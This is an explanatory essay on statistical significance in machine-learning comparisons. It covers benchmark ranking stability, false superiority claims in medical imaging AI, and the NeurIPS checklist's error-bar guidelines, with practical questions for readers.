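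Berrar recommends lowering the p-value threshold to 0.003 or less to get a replication probability of around 95%. The simple calculation requires a p-value of about 0.0003, but Berrar's formulas are for specific designs with several datasets or cross-validation folds. In practice, the chance of replication may be below 95% at either threshold, because researchers tend to publish results in which luck has exaggerated the gap.

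Recht (2025), in *Standard Error of What Now*, argues more broadly that many of the field's most important advances, such as the attention mechanism in language models, came from researchers following their intuition, and that nobody has shown that statistical guidelines improve conference papers. For a mathematics test with 15 questions, Recht suggests reading the answers, since it is interesting if a machine can solve even one. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of Pull Requests*, would demand only stronger norms about sharing code, data and models of researchers.

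Recht is right about claims that a model can do something. One checked proof of a hard theorem shows that a model can prove it, and a confidence interval would add nothing. But researchers also use such tests to rank models. If one model solves nine of the 15 questions and another solves eight, the gap of 6.7 percentage points could easily disappear on 15 new questions. Reading the answers might reveal which model reasons better, but the ranking alone is almost no evidence of it.

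Most of the other objections are arguments for better statistics. Drummond recommends replacing significance tests with confidence intervals, which show whether a gain is large enough to matter, and Berrar's earlier proposal of confidence curves has the same purpose. Berrar's calculation shows that a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence, but a paper that reports only two scores gives readers even less evidence. An unrepresentative test set is a problem for a bare score too. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of language-model benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their questions, so for most benchmarks even a carefully calculated interval covers only part of the uncertainty.

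Researchers have also used statistical tests to find errors that peer reviewers and award committees missed. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a 2025 position paper, describes one such case. A paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2022 claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. Carlini and colleagues replied that, according to statistical tests, the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative.

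### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Machine learning has made a surprising amount of progress by following published rankings, even though so many of them ignore uncertainty. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking the test data away, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years.

Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over between datasets much better than scores do. A model's accuracy can change a lot on a new dataset, even a similar one, but the better model usually stays ahead. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is as different as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch,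 the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is strong evidence for those designs. In one respect it is better than a p-value, because a p-value from ImageNet would apply only to more images of the same kind. But it covers important models that the field had already picked out, often after several groups had used them, so it is much weaker evidence for a new paper that claims a lead of 0.3 points.

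Hardt also doubts that the same stability extends to language models. These models are trained on huge collections of web text, and one model's training data may include more material resembling the test than another's. Hardt suggests training every model briefly on the same task data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding weak models can change the order of the leading ones. MMLU, a popular test of college-level knowledge, has 14,042 questions, so the margin of error at 85% accuracy is only about ±0.6 points, but that margin doesn't account for either problem.

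### Claims of superiority in medical imaging

Christodoulou and colleagues tried to estimate how often a published lead could be luck, using 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation. Two researchers extracted the data from each paper independently. More than 80% of the papers printed the best result in bold to support a claim that the new method was better. The median lead over the next-best method was 0.01 for both accuracy and the Dice score, which measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the correct one (1 is a perfect match). The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

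*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* calculates a "probability of false claims" for each paper that gives enough information. This is the probability that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first, given the published results. It can't exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher. The calculation is Bayesian, but its prior favours neither method, so the result is close to a one-sided p-value.

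| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers analysed | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The 86% would include a paper with a 6% probability of a false claim, even though that claim is very likely right, so it isn't the share of claims that are false. Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets because each image contains many pixels, so its Dice score is more informative than a single right or wrong answer.

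The weakest part of the study is its assumption about how often two classifiers are right on the same images. The papers almost never report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues measured it for five kinds of neural network on 12 other imaging tasks and used the median, 67%. That figure is impossibly low for accurate models. If classifiers A and B are right on 87% and 85% of 1,000 cases, they must both be right on at least 72%. The study's procedure then uses 72%, which implies that the two never fail on the same case. This gives a probability of about 12% that a claim that A is better is false, while the actual counts (60 cases where only A was right and 40 where only B was) give about 2%.

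Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with higher and lower values for the overlap, and their general conclusion held. The exact percentages may still be too high for accurate classifiers. But the calculation leaves out variation between random seeds and any tuning on the test set, both of which would make false claims more likely.

The main conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption. A lead of 0.01 on 500 images is five images. By the study's formula, the probability of a false claim is below 5% only if the two models disagree on seven images or fewer. An exact McNemar test needs a lead of at least six images, so a lead of five would not be significant whatever else the paper reported.

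Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that to support a lead of 0.01, a test set must be at least eight times the median size for classification (about 4,000 images) and ten times for segmentation (about 620 images). A researcher planning a new study would often need more images, because these figures assume that the observed lead will be as large as the true one.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks for

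NeurIPS introduced an author checklist in 2021. According to Recht, its only question about statistics was originally whether the authors had reported error bars, for example over several seeds. The organisers widened the question in 2023 to include other information about statistical significance, and added detailed guidelines in 2024.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reprints the guidelines in its own checklist. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind their main claims. They should also explain

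- which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the data split or the initial weights;
- how they calculated them, and under what assumptions;
- whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error.

Whether an error bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error can change how precise a result looks. If five seeds have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of their average is 0.8/√5 = 0.36 points, so an unlabelled "± 0.8" could mean a standard error of either 0.36 or 0.8 points. The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. For accuracies, a Wilson interval avoids this.

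Authors don't have to provide any of it. A copy of the instructions, *Paper Information Checklist*, says that "no" is acceptable with a proper justification, and gives the amount of computation required as an example. Some justifications are weaker. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) says it leaves out error bars where they "would not make sense" or would clutter the plots. Clutter is a fair reason to keep them off a plot, but the numbers could still go in a table.

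A "yes" doesn't guarantee a sound comparison either, because the guidelines include no questions about whether the comparison was paired, how many comparisons the authors made, or whether the results were independent. A researcher who runs an ordinary t-test on repeated cross-validation can truthfully answer "yes", even though the test may have a false positive rate above 70%.

### Questions for a reader

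Four questions cover most of what the checklist misses:

1. What did the researchers resample or repeat: test cases, seeds, training sets, or whole datasets?
2. How many independent cases were there?
3. Did they compare the models case by case?
4. How many comparisons did they make, including any they didn't report?

If a paper gives only two accuracies and the size of the test set, a reader can still do a quick check. Multiplying the gap in accuracy by the number of test cases gives the lead in cases, and a lead of five or fewer can't be significant in an exact two-sided McNemar test. A gap of more than about 2.8 times the standard error of one score is significant even without pairing. For models with about 85% accuracy on 500 cases, these limits are 1 point and 4.4 points. Between them, significance depends on how often the models disagree, so the reader has to ask the authors for the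 number of disagreements.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) is a good paper to try the questions on because it reports much more than a score. It argues that more capable language models forecast worse in the situations that matter most, and its evidence includes rank correlations across a panel of models. The researchers calculated each 95% interval from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the panel.

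They therefore resampled models, and each interval shows how much the correlation might change with a different panel of similar models, but not with different forecasting questions. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) instead resampled the test problems within each training run, so its intervals cover new problems but not new runs. Either choice can be right, but the intervals support different claims.

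The sample size for each correlation is the number of models, which varies by subject area, and the 10,000 resamples add no evidence. With 20 models and a rank correlation of −0.5, for example, a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.78 to −0.06, which is compatible with a strong relationship or almost none. Models from the same developer also tend to share training data and methods, so a panel with several of them has fewer independent cases than models, and the interval is probably too narrow.

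Unlike the correlations, the study's analysis of RLHF, a way of training language models on human judgements, uses pairing. It compares models within one family. The researchers calculated the difference between models on each forecast series and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. Pairing makes sense because some series are much harder to forecast than others, but the test assumes that the series are independent. If a single event, such as a financial crisis, disrupted many of them at once, the p-values would be too small.

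The paper reports correlations for several subject areas and marks significant results in its appendix tables with one, two or three stars. Its checklist answer doesn't mention a correction for multiple comparisons. If one star means a p-value below 0.05, as it usually does, a table of 20 tests would contain one starred result on average even if there were no real effects. The main tests and any pattern that recurs across subject areas therefore deserve more weight than a single star in the appendix.
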